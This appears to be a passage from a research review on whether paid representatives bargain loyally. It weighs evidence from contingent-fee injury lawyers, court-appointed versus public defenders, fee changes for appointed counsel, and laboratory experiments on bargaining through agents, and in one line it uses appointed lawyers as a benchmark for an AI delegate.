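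However, people may hire a lawyer because the insurer is disputing their claim, and disputed claims are likely to settle for less whoever handles them. Thomason also compared people who had lawyers with people who had none, so his results can't show whether hourly lawyers would have done better. He acknowledged that the state compensation board may have regulated the fees, in which case they would not be ordinary contingent fees.

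Car accident claims suggest the opposite. Kritzer (2002), in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees*, looked at claims in which the worst injury was a fracture of a weight-bearing bone. The insurer paid the policy maximum in 43 percent of cases with a lawyer and 31 percent of cases without one. He saw no obvious reason for the two groups to differ in other ways, but people with the worst fractures may be the most likely to hire a lawyer.

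New York City has much fuller records. Since 1957, its courts have required contingent-fee lawyers to file a "closing statement" at the end of an injury case, stating what the client recovered. The rule covers cases that settled before anyone sued and cases in which the client got nothing. For *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017), Helland, Klerman and colleagues obtained 292,689 statements from Manhattan and the Bronx for 2004 to 2013. About 84 percent of the cases settled, clients abandoned 13 percent, and judges or juries decided just over 1 percent.

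The average settlement was $89,168. The average recovery in cases that a judge or jury decided was $92,534, including the 71 percent in which the plaintiff got nothing. Plaintiffs who won received $315,187 on average.

These averages are a rough test of whether lawyers settle for too little. In a sample of 100 cases that the researchers read, the fee was nearly always one third of the recovery after expenses, the most the courts allow. A fixed share gives lawyers a reason to avoid trial. If New York lawyers often did so for that reason, and the tried cases were otherwise like the settled ones, trials should have brought in far more on average than settlements. They brought in less than 4 percent more, and many clients would give up that much to avoid a 71 percent chance of getting nothing.

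But the tried cases may have been weaker. If lawyers settled good claims cheaply and went to trial mainly when the insurer refused to pay, the settlement and trial averages could match even though clients with good claims were losing a lot of money. The trial average is also unstable, because at least a fifth of it comes from the 1 percent of decided cases with awards of about $2 million or more. Helland and colleagues were testing theories about which disputes reach trial, not whether lawyers are loyal. The courts also collect no matching statements from lawyers who charge by the hour.

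In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) compared each side's position in 2,054 cases where settlement talks had failed with the later verdict or arbitration award. Gage (2009), in *Making the right decision at mediation*, an article in a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that in more than 60 percent of cases, plaintiffs would have done better to accept the last offer. He puts their average loss at more than $40,000, excluding legal fees and expenses. Defendants made the wrong choice in less than 25 percent of cases.

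These plaintiffs seem to have held out too long, whereas critics of contingent fees complain that cases settle too soon. Both could be true, because the 2,054 cases include only those that reached a verdict and so leave out clients whose lawyers talked them into settling for too little.

A plaintiff may be right to refuse an offer that turns out to exceed the verdict. Suppose a defendant offers $40,000, and a trial would give the plaintiff a 30 percent chance of $200,000. Refusing would look like a mistake 70 percent of the time, but the trial is worth $60,000 on average before costs. A client on a contingent fee has an extra reason to go to trial because it costs her little or nothing more. Even if plaintiffs with contingent-fee lawyers made more of these apparent mistakes than plaintiffs who paid by the hour, the difference could come from the clients' own choices rather than disloyal advice.

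### Whether the conflict is routine

Calandrillo and colleagues argue that the conflict does serious harm because contingent fees push lawyers towards a "quick kill", a fast settlement that pays well for the time spent, when many clients would do better at trial. They first cite a government figure that only 4 percent of tort cases (mostly injury claims) went to trial in 2005. They count the other 96 percent as settled, which is too high because clients abandon many cases without receiving anything, as the New York records show. Settling also saves both sides the cost of a trial, so even perfectly loyal lawyers would settle most cases.

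Calandrillo and colleagues also cite Andrew Rosenfield's analysis of more than a hundred class actions, lawsuits in which lawyers represent a large group of people. The lawyers earned more from settlements than from trials, although trials take more work. Rosenfield concluded that they had probably accepted less for their clients in return for higher fees. In these cases, however, the lawyers negotiated their fees with the defendant. A defendant can't easily offer an injury lawyer higher fees for a lower settlement if the lawyer's contract fixes the fee at one third of the recovery.

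Their other evidence includes Thomason's results, the study of lawyers' hours, and Levitt and Syverson's disputed finding about real estate agents' own homes. They acknowledge that the study of hours did not show whether clients got worse results.

Kritzer had already called it a myth that contingent-fee lawyers and their clients are routinely in conflict. He accepts the arithmetic behind the criticism, and he thinks most of these lawyers are "extremely mindful of their own interests" when they settle, but he argues that those interests include future cases. Insurers make better offers to lawyers known to be willing to go to trial. Other lawyers refer clients to colleagues who get good results, often in return for part of the fee. Former clients also compare settlements, and someone who got $3,000 for a broken leg will probably hear from a coworker that the claim was worth far more. Baker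 (2002), in *Facts About Fees*, adds that a low settlement can reduce the price of similar claims the lawyer brings later.

In Wisconsin in 1995 and 1996, Kritzer surveyed 511 lawyers, who described 989 cases, interviewed 47 lawyers and insurance adjusters, and spent time inside three law practices. One lawyer made a point of being there when clients collected their settlement checks, and gave them his business card to pass on to friends. A partner at one practice thought it bad for business to take a fee larger than the client's own share, though the contract allowed it. The head of a firm that mailed advertisements to accident victims told Kritzer that 80 percent of its cases still came from past clients and the people they referred. Kritzer reports that lawyers regularly cut their fees and kept working on cases after further work had stopped being profitable for them.

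This is good evidence that lawyers want satisfied clients, but a client can be satisfied with a poor settlement. Calandrillo and colleagues doubt that one-time clients can judge the work, and Kritzer says that lawyers have various ways to manage clients' expectations. The Sydney home sellers who went back to the same agency did slightly worse than those who switched, so returning clients are not proof of good results. Lawyers who refer clients are better judges, and their opinion probably restrains a bad negotiator more than former clients' opinions do. One of the four lawyers Kritzer approached refused to be watched, so those he did watch may have been better than average, and they may also have been on their best behavior.

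In another review of the research, which Baker quotes, Kritzer found no empirical evidence that any type of fee makes unethical behavior more likely. This is somewhat reassuring, but so few studies had examined the question that they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Kritzer's best-known opponent, Lester Brickman, was mainly concerned with how much lawyers earn. In *Effective Hourly Rates of Contingency-Fee Lawyers* (2003), he estimated that injury lawyers' inflation-adjusted hourly earnings had risen by 1,000 to 1,400 percent since 1960 and often reached thousands of dollars. He inferred the increase from growth in average verdicts, with an allowance for punitive damages and class actions. He also argued that Kritzer's Wisconsin survey was unscientific and had missed the largest fees.

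In his reply, *Advocacy and Rhetoric vs. Scholarship and Evidence*, Kritzer (2004) accused Brickman of relying on anecdotes and horror stories. Kritzer wrote that he had used the word "unscientific" only for a small preliminary survey, and that the main survey included several fees of $1 million or more. About 4 percent of that survey's cases paid at least $1,000 an hour, and the highest paid $4,473, but the median was $167. In two national samples of federal cases from the early 1990s, the medians were $127 and $108 an hour.

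Kritzer has the better evidence on what a typical case pays, because he asked about hours and fees in particular cases, even if many of the hours were estimates. But lawyers' earnings tell us little about their loyalty to clients. A lawyer who makes $1,000 an hour may have settled a good claim for too little after two phone calls, or may have needed only two calls to persuade the insurer to pay in full.

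### Old records and different clients

The best comparisons of hours and demands come from cases that ended in 1978. Kritzer did his fieldwork in Wisconsin thirty years ago, and the New York statements stop in 2013. No study since 2020 appears to have made a new comparison of settlements by fee type. The recent article by Calandrillo and colleagues uses older data.

In *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, Helland and Klerman (2024) returned to the New York closing statements, for 2003 to 2013, to study who makes claims. Claims per resident were about 9 percent lower for each additional $10,000 in a neighborhood's median income. Poorer people are injured more often, which explains part of the difference, and they are more likely to pursue small claims.

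That study affects how to count what a conflict of interest costs a client, though it doesn't show whether the settlements were fair. A client who can't afford an hourly fee may have to choose between a contingent-fee lawyer and no lawyer at all. If her claim is worth $30,000 and her lawyer settles it for $24,000 because he is eager to settle, she loses her share of the other $6,000. But after his one-third fee she still takes home $16,000, which she might not have received without him.

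More places could collect records like New York's, and *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland Stergar, 2026) recommends closing statements over fee caps. Newer statements would show what clients receive now, but not what their claims were worth. Kritzer notes that a client could find out by paying a second lawyer to assess the offer, but that this almost never happens. The files therefore show the settlement the client accepted, without an independent estimate of what a loyal lawyer could have got for her.

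The next best comparison would be between her settlement and one reached for a similar client who paid by the hour, but such clients are hard to find. In the sample that Kritzer and colleagues used to study hours, 84 percent of the contingent-fee lawyers represented individuals, while most hourly lawyers worked for organizations. Among plaintiffs' lawyers whose cases involved only torts, 210 worked for a contingent fee and 14 by the hour. A 1991 Federal Trade Commission report, cited by Calandrillo and colleagues, found that 97 percent of lawyers took injury cases only on a contingent fee. An injury client who pays by the hour is therefore unusual, and may be rich or have a claim that no lawyer would take for a share of the winnings. Either could affect her settlement regardless of what her lawyer did. A fairer comparison would need clients who did not choose their lawyer or the fee.

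## Cases where lawyers or their fees were assigned from outside

Criminal courts offer something close to that comparison. American governments have to provide a lawyer for defendants too poor to hire one, and the defendants often can't choose which lawyer they get. If a clerk assigns lawyers in strict rotation, each kind of lawyer should get similar defendants, so a difference in sentences probably comes from the lawyers. A similar comparison is possible when a court or legislature changes the fee for every case in a county, because neither lawyer nor client chose the new terms.

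Criminal defense is also largely negotiation. Most cases end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant admits guilt, usually in return for a lesser charge or shorter sentence. The lawyer bargains with the prosecutor and advises the client whether to accept an offer. Most states ban contingent fees in criminal cases (Lee, 2021, *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*), so defense lawyers earn a salary, an hourly fee or a flat fee.

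### Murder cases in Philadelphia

In 1993, Philadelphia began assigning every fifth poor defendant charged with murder to the Defender Association, a nonprofit with salaried lawyers. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. A clerk kept count in a logbook, which made it hard for anyone to influence who got which kind of lawyer. Anderson and Heaton (2012) studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005 in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* The two groups were similar in age, criminal record and neighborhood.

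Many defendants later changed lawyers, for example because the Defender Association had once represented a witness in the case. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59.2 percent of those first assigned to a public defender still had one, and so did 15.5 percent of the other group. Sorting defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the problem of choice. Anderson and Heaton instead compared the groups as the clerk had first divided them, and scaled up the difference to allow for the switching. Life sentences went to 26.2 percent of the group first assigned appointed lawyers and 19.5 percent of the group first assigned public defenders. The effect of actually having a public defender is then a reduction of

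(26.2 − 19.5) / (59.2 − 15.5) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

The table gives the estimates after adjusting for the defendant's age, record and charges.

| Outcome | Defendants first assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
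| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19 percent, life sentences by 62 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent. The result for life sentences is the most reliable, because it also appears without the adjustments and in a comparison of co-defendants in the same case. The effect on murder convictions is only 5 percentage points without the adjustments, which could easily be chance.

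Anderson and Heaton also used the method of most earlier studies, grouping defendants by the lawyer they had at arraignment and adjusting for the same facts. With this method, they estimated a reduction in life sentences of less than 5 points. If the random assignment is sound, the older method missed more than two thirds of the effect. Similar errors could affect the civil studies that compare clients who chose their own lawyers.

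The public defenders seem to have done better mainly through bargaining. Their clients were about as likely as other defendants to be convicted of some charge, but much more likely to plead guilty, probably to lesser charges that carried no life sentence.

The appointed lawyers had little financial reason to bargain this way. They received $1,333 for a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. Five full days of trial paid as much as all the preparation. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not, the median preparation time was 436 hours. For that many hours, $1,333 comes to about $3 an hour. Persuading a young client and his family to accept a plea can take many hours, and the lawyer received no extra pay for them. A flat fee for the whole case would have favored a quick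 plea, but the extra pay for days in court gave these lawyers more reason to go to trial.

Anderson and Heaton interviewed twenty judges and lawyers, who described a second conflict. The judges who appointed lawyers also had to keep cases moving and pay for the defense out of the court's budget, so a lawyer who wanted more appointments had a reason to avoid long motions and expensive experts. At least one appointed lawyer denied that this influenced anyone's work.

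Another appointed lawyer thought time spent with clients was overrated, and when a client wanted a trial, he generally accepted the decision. He criticized the public defenders for meeting clients repeatedly to talk them into pleading guilty. His approach respects the client's stated wishes, but fidelity also means using the lawyer's knowledge to serve the client's ends. A defendant who insists on a trial without understanding how likely it is to bring a life sentence has not benefited from that knowledge.

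Public defenders and appointed lawyers also differed in more than money and conflicts. Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and social workers, and could hire some experts without asking a judge. Appointed lawyers mostly practiced alone, and judges sometimes refused their requests for experts. Anderson had worked in another unit of the Defender Association, which might have influenced how he interpreted the interviews but could not have affected the clerk's rotation.

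Philadelphia's fees were unusually low, but public defenders also did better in San Francisco. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants there and found that having a public defender reduced the chance of prison by 22 percent and the length of prison sentences by 10 percent.

### The same lawyer, hired or appointed

Low fees for appointed cases might attract bad lawyers, or they might lead good lawyers to do less. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) separates these two effects using records of 64,209 felony charges in Bexar County (San Antonio), Texas. Two thirds of the lawyers took both appointed cases and paying clients in the same year, so the researchers could compare the same lawyer's results in both roles.

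The conviction rate was 18.3 percentage points higher for clients of appointed lawyers than for paying clients. Differences between the cases, such as the charge, the judge and the defendant's record, explained 44 percent of this gap. Differences between the lawyers explained about 10 percent, which could be due to chance. The remaining 46 percent, or about 8 percentage points, was the gap between appointed and paying clients whom the same lawyer represented in similar cases in the same year.

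Agan and colleagues suspect that the remainder arises partly because lawyers put less effort into appointed cases. Paying clients' freedom to pick lawyers who suit them seems a less likely explanation, because defendants who happened to get an appointed lawyer of their own race, or one with a nearby office or more experience, did not do noticeably better.

The fees give appointed lawyers a reason to spend less time on a case. A lawyer could collect a flat fee of $500 for an appointed case that ended in a guilty plea, which would pay for two and a half hours at $200 an hour, the median private rate in San Antonio. The lawyer could instead bill by the hour at a lower rate, but a judge might cut the bill. Lawyers chose the flat fee in 75 percent of cases. They finished appointed cases 12.5 percent sooner than similar cases for paying clients. In a small survey, lawyers who did both kinds of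 work reported spending an average of 16.3 hours on an appointed felony case and 26.7 hours on a privately paid one.

This comparison is weaker than Philadelphia's in one respect, because paying clients chose their lawyers. A family that can raise the money for a lawyer may also be able to find witnesses or offer the defendant a job. When Agan and colleagues compared cases in which the same defendant had an appointed lawyer in one and a hired lawyer in another, the gap in convictions largely disappeared, although gaps in incarceration, fines and sentence length remained. They give this test little weight, since someone who can suddenly afford a lawyer has probably had other changes in his life. That objection is fair, but some of the 8 points may still come from differences between the clients.

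Appointment affects the lawyer's fee, but it also leaves the defendant with much less influence over the lawyer than a paying client, who can fire him or recommend him to friends.

### When only the fee changes

North Carolina came closer to changing only the fee. In June 2017, six counties replaced the hourly fee for appointed lawyers with a flat fee per case in the lower criminal court, which mostly hears minor offenses. Officials based the flat fees on the average hours for each type of case, so lawyers could expect to earn about as much as before. Lee compared those counties with counties that kept the hourly fee.

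Under the flat fee, defendants' chance of conviction rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 11 percent, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Their chance of incarceration rose by 4.6 points, or 37 percent. Lawyers reported working 11 percent fewer hours on each case and became 36 percent more likely to close it on the day they first met the client. Some of the drop in hours may reflect a change in reporting, since lawyers on a flat fee no longer gain by rounding up, but the increase in same-day closings is harder to explain that way. Lee found no significant change in the mix of lawyers who took these cases, so the same kinds of lawyers seem to have behaved differently.

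Officials chose the six counties for their size and fairly typical results rather than at random, and something else might have changed there in 2017. Lee checked how often a random choice of six counties would produce effects this large, and the main results held up. But Lee reports that Schwall's 2018 study of South Carolina's switch to flat-fee contracts found a 48 percent fall in lawyers' hours and no effect on defendants' results. The South Carolina change covered the whole state, which makes its effect harder to isolate, but the two studies still disagree about whether clients were worse off when lawyers worked fewer hours.

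Officials in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, changed appointed lawyers' fees to influence their choices. Until 1988, the courts paid these lawyers for each task, such as a motion or a day of trial. The jail was overcrowded, and officials believed that many defendants were pleading guilty "unnecessarily" late, often on the day of trial, because delay earned their lawyers more. The chief judges replaced these payments with a flat fee that rose with the maximum sentence, from $475 for a two-year offense to $1,400 for first-degree murder. They set each fee at the average of past payments so that total spending would stay the same.

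Lawyers challenged the new fees in *Recorder's Court Bar Ass'n v. Wayne Circuit Court* (1993). Tyrone Gillespie, a judge whom the Michigan Supreme Court appointed to establish the facts, heard 32 witnesses. He agreed that cases were moving faster but concluded that the fees encouraged lawyers to persuade clients to plead guilty. He wrote that a lawyer could earn $100 an hour for a guilty plea but $15 an hour or less by going to trial, and that lawyers were neglecting essential motions. The court struck down the fees because they bore too little relation to the work each lawyer did.

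Officials thus said the old fees led lawyers to delay pleas, while Gillespie said the new ones led lawyers to rush them. Both accounts fit the incentives, but they rest on testimony and impressions. Nobody measured whether defendants received longer sentences after 1988. Under the Wayne County Indigent Defense Services Department's *Fee Schedule* (2025), administrators rather than judges now review many appointed lawyers' bills, partly to protect the lawyers' independence.

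In civil cases, some legislatures have limited contingent fees. Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, compared states in 1992 and examined medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after such a limit. They found that hourly fees led to more low-quality suits and slower settlements. Both results fit the simple theory of fees. But faster settlement under contingent fees could mean either that clients avoided a needless delay or that their lawyers settled for too little. A limit on fees may also change which injured people find a lawyer, so clients before and after the limit may differ.

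### Injured workers with and without a lawyer

A lawyer with a conflict of interest may still be much better than no lawyer. Savych and Neumark (2024), in *Unresolved Conflict in Workers' Compensation*, used more than 950,000 claims from 31 states to estimate how much lawyers add to the payments injured workers receive for lost income and lasting disability. Workers with worse injuries tend to receive more anyway and are more likely to hire a lawyer, so comparing payments with and without a lawyer would overstate the lawyer's effect.

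To isolate the effect of having a lawyer, Savych and Neumark used two circumstances that make injured workers more likely to hire one without making their claims more valuable. One was living in an area where even workers with simple injuries, such as cuts and bruises, often hire lawyers. The other was a delay in the insurer's first payment, which can worry workers enough to hire one. They estimated that having a lawyer raised a worker's benefits by $7,700 to $12,400, compared with an average benefit of about $19,000 in the data.

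The method fails if those circumstances affect benefits in some other way. For example, an insurer that pays late because it doubts the claim may also fight harder over the amount. Lawyers and officials whom the researchers interviewed thought that a delay should not change the value of a valid claim. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A version of the analysis that measures proportional changes implies that lawyers multiply benefits by four or five, which is hard to reconcile with the dollar figures unless the gains are proportionally much larger on small claims.

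Workers usually pay the lawyer out of the award. If the fee were 20 percent of the whole award, a gain of $7,700 would leave the worker ahead on any award below $38,500. The estimate compares having a real lawyer with having none, so it already reflects whatever workers lost because their lawyers settled too early or did too little. It does not measure how much more a perfectly loyal lawyer would have won.

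Thomason, by contrast, had earlier found that lawyers reduced settlements in New York, but Savych and Neumark consider this finding unconvincing because it depends on statistical assumptions about which workers hire lawyers. Both results could also be true, since Savych and Neumark measured total benefits. Lawyers might win workers more money overall while still settling some claims for less than they should.

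### Separating pay from workload, resources and skill

North Carolina provides the best estimate of the effect of the form of pay alone, because the expected amount of pay and the mix of lawyers hardly changed. Convictions rose 4.7 points there, more than half the 8-point gap that Agan and colleagues found for the same lawyer in Texas. But the offenses were different, and San Antonio lawyers often charge paying clients flat fees too, though larger ones. The amount of pay may therefore explain more of the Texas gap than the form does.

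Evidence from the federal courts suggests that some of the gap has causes other than flat fees. Anderson and Heaton describe a study by Radha Iyengar in which federal public defenders obtained expected sentences 16 percent shorter than those of appointed lawyers, who were paid by the hour. In Philadelphia, where appointed lawyers worked for flat fees, public defenders reduced average sentences by 31 percent. The larger reduction in Philadelphia could come from the flat fees, but lawyers may also have more influence over the result in murder cases, like those in Philadelphia, than in the less serious cases that Iyengar studied.

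Neither a salaried public defender nor a lawyer on a flat fee earns more for spending an extra hour on a case. But the lawyer on flat fees can use that hour to earn another fee, and Philadelphia did not limit how many cases a lawyer could accept. Low fees led some lawyers to take more cases than they could prepare properly, so pay accounts for part of the apparent effect of workload. Low fees also drove some respected lawyers away from appointed work, which makes it hard to separate the effect of skill from the effect of pay in Philadelphia. In Texas, by contrast, differences between lawyers explained little of the gap in convictions.

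No study measures how much each of these causes contributes to the Philadelphia gap, and a benchmark based on either group's results would reflect all of them. An AI delegate that matched the appointed lawyers would perform as well as licensed professionals with experience of serious cases, but its clients would still be 16 percentage points more likely to get life in prison than a public defender's clients.

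## Laboratory bargaining through representatives

Experiments can separate the effect of a representative's pay from the effects of workload, resources and skill, because the experimenter can change the pay and keep everything else the same. The experimenter also chooses both sides' reservation prices, so she can calculate how much of the bargaining range the representative won and count a failed negotiation as zero.

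Suppose an experimenter tells sellers to accept nothing below $400,000 and buyers to pay no more than $440,000. Half the sellers, chosen at random, keep the gains, while the other half sell for someone else and earn a fixed fee. If the first group gets $432,000 on average and the second gets $426,000, the $6,000 difference is a direct estimate of what the conflict of interest costs. The two groups should be equally skilled, and they are selling the same imaginary house, so unrecorded differences between houses can't explain the gap.

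### House sales through an intermediary

Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, compared simulated property sales with an agent, with a mediator and with no intermediary. Prices were higher with an agent than with no intermediary, but more of the talks ended without a deal. Using a mediator did not affect the price. Yavas, Miceli and Sirmans (2001), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Impact of Intermediaries on the Outcome*, also found higher prices and fewer agreements when buyers and sellers dealt through a broker. This pattern held whether or not the broker knew the range of likely reservation prices. Talks through a broker also took longer but had fewer rounds of bargaining.

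A higher price sounds like good representation, but a commission could produce it without any skill. If the seller needs $400,000 after paying a 6 percent commission, she can't accept less than

$400,000 / 0.94 = $425,532

The commission shrinks the bargaining range from $40,000 to about $14,500, which makes a breakdown more likely. It also raises the midpoint of the range from $420,000 to about $432,800. A seller who agreed on the new midpoint would get a price almost $13,000 higher but take home about $13,000 less than at the old midpoint without the commission.

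The agent then has a reason to cut her commission when the range is narrow. If the buyer could pay only $420,000, no deal would be possible unless the agent accepted less than about 4.8 percent. In another experiment, Bazerman and colleagues found that agents' commissions were a smaller percentage of the price when the bargaining range was narrower.

The higher prices conflict with evidence from real sales, where using an agent had no effect on prices in Madison and seemed to lower them at Stanford. This may be because a buyer in an experiment can bid for only one property, so the seller can pass on part of the commission, while a real buyer can consider other houses. Yavas and colleagues suggest that brokers may be useful mainly for bringing buyers and sellers together rather than for bargaining. That fits the Stanford result, since sellers there reached the same buyers with or without an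 agent.

The breakdowns may depend on how good the intermediary is. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of real negotiations between businesses over used cars, in which a company's employees mediated by telephone. High-performing mediators were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers, because they helped the two sides agree sooner, not because they pushed sides that disagreed to keep negotiating. The mediators worked for neither side, so these results are evidence about the effect of an intermediary's skill but not of loyalty.

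### Price limits and failed deals

A client who doubts her representative can give him a price limit. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) let clients set such limits and found that bargaining through representatives wasted substantially more of the possible gains than bargaining face to face.

In the experiment reported in Haruvy and Roth's *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), the principal and representative had two minutes alone to discuss strategy, and the principal set a limit that the representative had to obey. About 15 percent of negotiations through representatives failed, compared with 6 percent when principals bargained in person. Paying representatives a fixed fee instead of a commission gave them no reason to seek a better price, but it had little effect on the failure rate. Principals made up for the fixed fee by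 setting tighter limits. According to Haruvy and Roth, these limits were the main cause of the failures.

If the two sides would otherwise have split a $40,000 bargaining range equally, nine more failures in every hundred negotiations would cost each side an average of $1,800 per negotiation. This loss would not show up in sale prices, because a failed negotiation has no price. The loss is a monitoring cost that the principal pays even if the representative is perfectly loyal.

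Talking more seems to have helped. In a version with four consultations instead of one, the side with a representative won a larger share.

### The same people as principals and representatives

Haruvy and Roth's own experiment comes closest to the comparison between real estate agents' own homes and their clients' homes, because the same participants made offers both for themselves and for others. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. They added a representative, who makes the offer for the proposer and earns nothing from the result. The sum was ten tokens, worth $2 in total, and each version had forty participants recruited online.

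In one version, the proposer could only tell the representative how much to offer, and the representative could ignore the request. Each representative decided what to offer for every possible request. Each extra token requested raised the offer by 0.43 of a token in one sample and 0.33 in another, compared with one full token if the representatives had been perfectly obedient.

The representatives' own tastes also affected their offers. Representatives who were more generous with their own money tended to be more generous with the principal's, although the relationship was statistically significant in only one of the two samples. The table uses Haruvy and Roth's estimates to predict the offers of a representative who would give away five of his own tokens.

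| What the principal wants to offer | Predicted offer, first sample | Predicted offer, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 tokens | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 | 6.1 |

A principal who wanted to keep eight tokens would therefore keep six or seven. Few principals would have noticed such a large departure, because on average they wanted to offer about half, as many representatives would have done anyway.

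A representative can also serve the principal by disobeying. Responders in ultimatum games often reject offers below a fifth of the total. If a responder would refuse anything less than three tokens, a representative who offers 3.3 instead of the 2 his principal wanted saves the principal from getting nothing. The experiment therefore measures obedience, not loyalty. But the representatives also offered less than the principal wanted when the principal was very generous, so they weren't only trying to avoid rejection. They seem to have combined the principal's wishes with their own idea of a fair split.

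The principal's limit influenced offers even when it did not restrict them. In another version, the proposer set the most that the representative could offer. Raising this maximum by one token raised the intended offer by about 0.2 to 0.4 of a token, after adjusting for offers that the limit had capped. If house buyers' agents behaved the same way, a buyer who raised his limit by $10,000 "just in case" could end up paying $2,000 to $4,000 more. Setting a minimum offer had a similar effect in one sample but no clear effect in the other.

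The representatives had nothing to gain or lose, so these results show how far people follow a principal's wishes without any reward, but not how much a competing interest would change their behavior.

People can also bargain better for others than for themselves. Emily Amanatullah, a management researcher, asked men and women to negotiate a starting salary in a simulation. Women asked for $7,000 less than men on average, but only when negotiating for themselves, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). Her coauthor Michael Morris said in a Columbia Business School release that women are not less capable bargainers but are managing how others will see them. Amanatullah suggested teaching women to approach their own negotiations as if they were speaking for someone else. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) also report that whether people negotiate for themselves or for someone else matters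 more for women than for men.

This complicates the own-account baseline. A lawyer who bargains hard for her clients but fears seeming greedy when she asks for a raise would look more than perfectly loyal if her results for clients were measured against her own raise. The problem is probably smaller for real estate agents selling their own homes, since asking for a high house price is less personal than asking for a high salary. Still, what professionals get for themselves may not be the most they could get for anyone.

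### Changing how the representative earns money

Giving the representative a stake in the result can help the principal. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) also used the ultimatum game, but let proposers decide how much the representative would earn from each possible offer. Proposers who used representatives ended up with a larger share, whether they had to use one or chose to. This may be because a responder who rejects a stingy offer also punishes the representative, who may not deserve it.

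Responders did worse when they used a representative whose contract the proposer couldn't see. Fershtman and Gneezy think this happened because proposers expected a hired representative to be more willing to accept a tough offer. If so, even a representative who did nothing wrong could cost the responder money.

Haruvy and Roth also describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) in which representatives competed for work. They earned a fixed fee each time a principal hired them to divide money with someone who could not refuse the split. Having a representative made little difference in the first five rounds. But principals kept choosing the representatives who had given away the least, and over time the recipients' share fell towards zero. Because the fee was fixed, the representatives' incentive to keep more for the principal came from the hope of being hired again. This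 supports Kritzer's argument that lawyers' interests include their future cases. However, principals in the experiment could see exactly how well each representative had done, which most injury clients cannot.

Competition does not always have this effect. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment in which the other side could reject offers. Principals who had to hire representatives in a competitive market made significantly more generous offers than principals who made their own. They conclude that the power to reject and the terms of the representative's contract can both change the result. Changing the rules can therefore make representatives look greedier or more generous than their principals, so no single experiment gives a general figure for how much a conflict of interest harms principals.

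Two experiments are closer to the work of lawyers. In *Using Neuroeconomics Experiments to Study Tort Reform* (McCabe and Inglis, 2007), participants played the plaintiff's or defendant's lawyer and had three minutes to settle by exchanging offers over a computer network. If they failed, both sides paid court costs and the computer picked an award at random between a minimum and a maximum. With limits of $4 and $8, for example, the plaintiff could expect an average of $6 before costs. The defendant's lawyer kept whatever remained of a $75 budget, and the plaintiff's lawyer had an incentive modeled on a contingent fee.

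Lawyers who did not bear the cost of a trial settled less often than those who did. They bargained more aggressively and got larger settlements, as their fee incentives would predict, but on balance their plaintiffs were worse off. A record of settlements alone would make these lawyers look like the better representatives, because it would omit the cases that went to trial.

McCabe and Inglis could also identify mistaken refusals more clearly than Kiser and colleagues, because they knew the average award in each case and not just the verdict. In 46 percent of the cases that went to trial, both sides had received offers better for them than the trial's expected result. They think bargainers became emotionally committed to their positions as they made concessions. If so, some bad refusals in real cases may come from stubbornness rather than a lawyer's fee.

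*Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation* (Gabuthy, Peterle and Tisserand, 2021) compared flat fees with contingent fees. It also varied whether each side paid its own trial costs or the loser paid for both (the English rule). The combination of contingent fees and the English rule gave lawyers the strongest incentive to work hard. This fits the evidence from North Carolina, where lawyers worked fewer hours after a switch to flat fees. But this combination also encouraged frivolous lawsuits, so a fee that makes lawyers work harder for their clients can still harm the people they sue.

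### Choosing a representative

A client's choice of representative can also affect how well the client does. Suppose two people in a lawsuit would both save money by sharing their documents, but each would gain by hiding documents while the other shared. Neither trusts the other, so both hide. The legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that each could avoid this outcome by hiring a lawyer known for cooperating. Such a lawyer would be reluctant to cheat, because a good reputation is worth more to her than a win in one case.

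Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, found in a laboratory experiment that principals who chose cooperative representatives could sustain more cooperation than they managed on their own. The result depended on clear rules for choosing the representatives, and Mnookin was testing his own theory. The experiment therefore shows that lawyers can help clients cooperate, but not that they usually do.

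A lawyer who refuses to hide a document, even though hiding it would help her client win, may be doing what the client hired her to do. An evaluator who saw only that decision might call it disloyal.

However, clients who choose their own representatives may prefer aggressive ones. In *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining*, Hagmann and Feiler (2020) found that clients chose representatives who were too aggressive and whose views were more extreme than those of the available representatives in general. Both sides did worse than they would have with randomly assigned representatives, and either could have gained by choosing someone milder.

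Croson and Mnookin studied disputes in which both sides gain from cooperating, while Hagmann and Feiler studied bargaining over how to divide something, where toughness seems more useful than it is. Real lawsuits involve both cooperation and division. Kritzer observed that insurers make better offers to lawyers who are willing to go to trial, which suggests that some toughness helps clients, though they may hire lawyers who are too tough.

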